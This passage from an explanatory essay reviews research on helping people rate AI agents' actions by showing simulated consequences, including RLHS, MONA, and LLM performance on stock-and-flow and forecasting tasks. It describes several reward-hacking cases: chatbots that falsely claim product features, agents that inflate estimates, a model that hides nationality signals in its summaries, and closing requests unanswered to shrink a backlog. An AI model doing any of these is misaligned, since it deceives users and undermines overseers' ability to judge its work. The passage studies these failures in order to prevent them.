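Another approach is to show people an action's consequences before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this for chatbots that give advice. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the chatbot learns to produce ones that rate well. But people usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so a shopping chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has a feature.

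In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a customer first makes a decision based on a chatbot's advice. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether a television has the feature the customer needed. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback.

In the main experiments, a customer in an imaginary shop needed a particular feature and had to ask the chatbot which of three products had it. Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,860 when a suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

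Another language model played the customer and evaluator during training. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. When training used simulated outcomes, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had half of 200 people talk to a chatbot trained with immediate feedback and the other half talk to one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants decided whether to buy a product, rated the chatbot, and rated it again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

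| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, even though one chatbot led people to make much worse decisions. After people learned the outcomes, the ratings differed by more than a point, which is far too much to be due to chance. This is direct evidence that people judge an AI system's advice better when they know its consequences.

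This is weaker evidence that a simulation would help overseers with a growing backlog. These people learned what was true of the product, whereas a simulated outcome can be wrong. They also didn't have to think about accumulation, since a television either has the feature or lacks it, and their ratings were not used to train the chatbots. In a separate check, most people preferred the same chatbot as the AI evaluator did in each of ten scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement between the majority and the evaluator could be as low as about 70%.

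For the backlog, an overseer would see the three totals for day 30 before rating the action, without having to calculate them. The length of the simulation still matters. Liang and colleagues prove that the largest possible error from cutting a simulation short shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1), where N is the number of steps simulated and γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If each day counts 1% less than the previous one (γ = 0.99), a 30-day simulation could still be wrong by up to 73% of the largest possible difference between two actions. That is a worst case, but a short simulation can mislead in the backlog example too, where stopping before day 15 would make A look better.

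### Can a language model do the calculation?

A language model could build the projection for the overseer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas tested how well ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek handle stocks and flows by giving them two exams from a graduate course at Boğaziçi University. The instructor graded the models' answers the same way as the 28 students' answers.

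ChatGPT and Gemini beat the class average on both exams. But on a question that involved drawing a stock from its flows, and a net flow from its stock, ChatGPT scored 80%, Gemini 60% and DeepSeek 13%, compared with a class average of 91%. The models lost many of these marks because they described the curves in words instead of drawing them. Most of the descriptions were reasonable, and an overseer might find a correct description as useful as a graph. Çetiner and colleagues also gave the models almost no instructions, and newer models have come out since. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that language models can't work out a stock from its flows.

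An exam question supplies the relevant flows, while in practice someone has to find them. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested a language model on more realistic problems, in which demand can change and orders can arrive late or go missing. On 1,320 problems, a model that could see the recommendation of a standard ordering formula scored 0.538, compared with 0.494 for the model alone and 0.445 for the formula alone. (Higher scores mean more profit.)

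They also ran a classroom experiment with 69 people. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help in each.

| Who made the decisions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Person with the language model's advice and reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model with the formula's advice and occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

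People did significantly better with the language model's advice and reasons than with the formula's advice. The comparison doesn't show how much either kind of advice helped, because everyone in it received advice.

The setup in the last row is the closest to overseeing an agent. The model placed the orders, and a person could give it strategic guidance every four periods. These teams did no better than the model on its own. People who only step in occasionally may follow the stock less closely than people who place every order, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. Guiding a model is also a different task from rating its actions.

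Baek and colleagues found that language models can struggle to track orders in transit and sometimes mistake random variation for a real change in demand. People could step in when the model failed to notice that orders had gone missing. Orders in transit are an easily missed stock, like the units in production in Strohhecker's game, so an overseer who uses a model's projection should check which stocks it includes.

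Other researchers have tested language models in the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain in which orders and deliveries take time to arrive. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) notes that a model can make different decisions from one run to the next, even when demand and the state of the supply chain are the same. An overseer could ask for several projections to see how much they vary, though this wouldn't reveal an error common to all of them. *AIM-Bench* (2025) and *EnterpriseBench* (2026) also include the game. Such tests measure how well a model manages a stock, not how well it helps a person judge someone else's decision.

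There is better evidence that AI assistance can help people make forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and Park (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult a language model. People with either of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than people with a less powerful model that gave no specific forecasting advice. One advanced assistant was designed to give good advice, and the other, which helped almost as much, was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Without one unusual question, the gains were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the flawed one.

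*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't show why the assistants helped. They may have supplied useful facts or just made people think for longer. Better human forecasts would therefore be weak evidence that an assistant's own reasoning was sound.

The benefit may also depend on how far ahead people look. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand forecasting. Automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while human involvement improved accuracy over long periods in stable conditions. Overseers also have to look far ahead, but conditions may not be stable if an agent keeps changing how a support desk works.

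### When the projection is wrong or comes from the agent

A projection of the backlog depends heavily on the estimate that B adds 4 closures a day.

| Extra closures a day under B | Day when A and B are equal | Backlog under B on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 380 |
| 3 | 20 | 410 |
| 2 | 30 | 440 |
| 1 | 60 | 470 |

For an overseer who cares about the backlog on day 30, B is better only if it adds more than 2 closures a day. The overseer's only estimate of that increase may come from the agent that proposed the change. The agent could then earn a higher rating by claiming 4 extra closures a day when the true figure is 1, and a graph that accurately plots the false figure might make the claim more convincing.

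Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that under MONA, the agent still benefits from making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. They also warn that letting the agent explain its action before the rating can make single-step reward hacks more likely.

Liang and colleagues try to solve this by keeping the simulation separate from the chatbot's advice. The model that simulates the outcome doesn't have to see the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by misleading the simulator. This worked fairly well even when the simulator was the same model as the chatbot, with an average utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. For the backlog, a separate model could estimate B's effect from the desk's records and a neutral description of the change. But if it was the same model as the agent, it might make the same mistakes.

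Farquhar and colleagues see a danger in simulated outcomes even when nobody misleads the simulator. In another of their experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant each loan. The data rewarded decisions that used nationality. When the researchers based approval on the simulated decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the model in training began to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. The copy's decisions scored better because it used these hints, so the approval rewarded the hidden signal.

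The same could happen with the backlog. Suppose a third action closes every request more than a week old without answering it. The simulator would correctly show the backlog falling, and an overseer who looked only at the graph would approve, but would probably object after reading a description of the action.

One way to reduce this risk is to have the overseer judge how the action affects each flow, and use the tool only to add up the flows. Approval would still depend on the overseer understanding the plan, which Farquhar and colleagues consider one of the safer arrangements. They consider it much less safe to base approval on the result of letting the agent carry out its whole plan in a simulator. Using outside forecasters, such as traders in a prediction market, falls between the two in safety. Traders might notice a hidden hack and correctly predict a high reward without telling the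 overseer why.

Checking a projection against what happens is also harder here. The manager of a medicine depot can count the boxes and correct the forecast, but under MONA, approval should not depend on the observed consequences of the agent's action. If the overseer gave B a lower rating after seeing that it added only 1 closure a day, the agent would be learning from outcomes again, and the incentive for reward hacking could return. The overseer could instead base the estimate on similar changes that staff made before the agent arrived, if the desk kept records of them.
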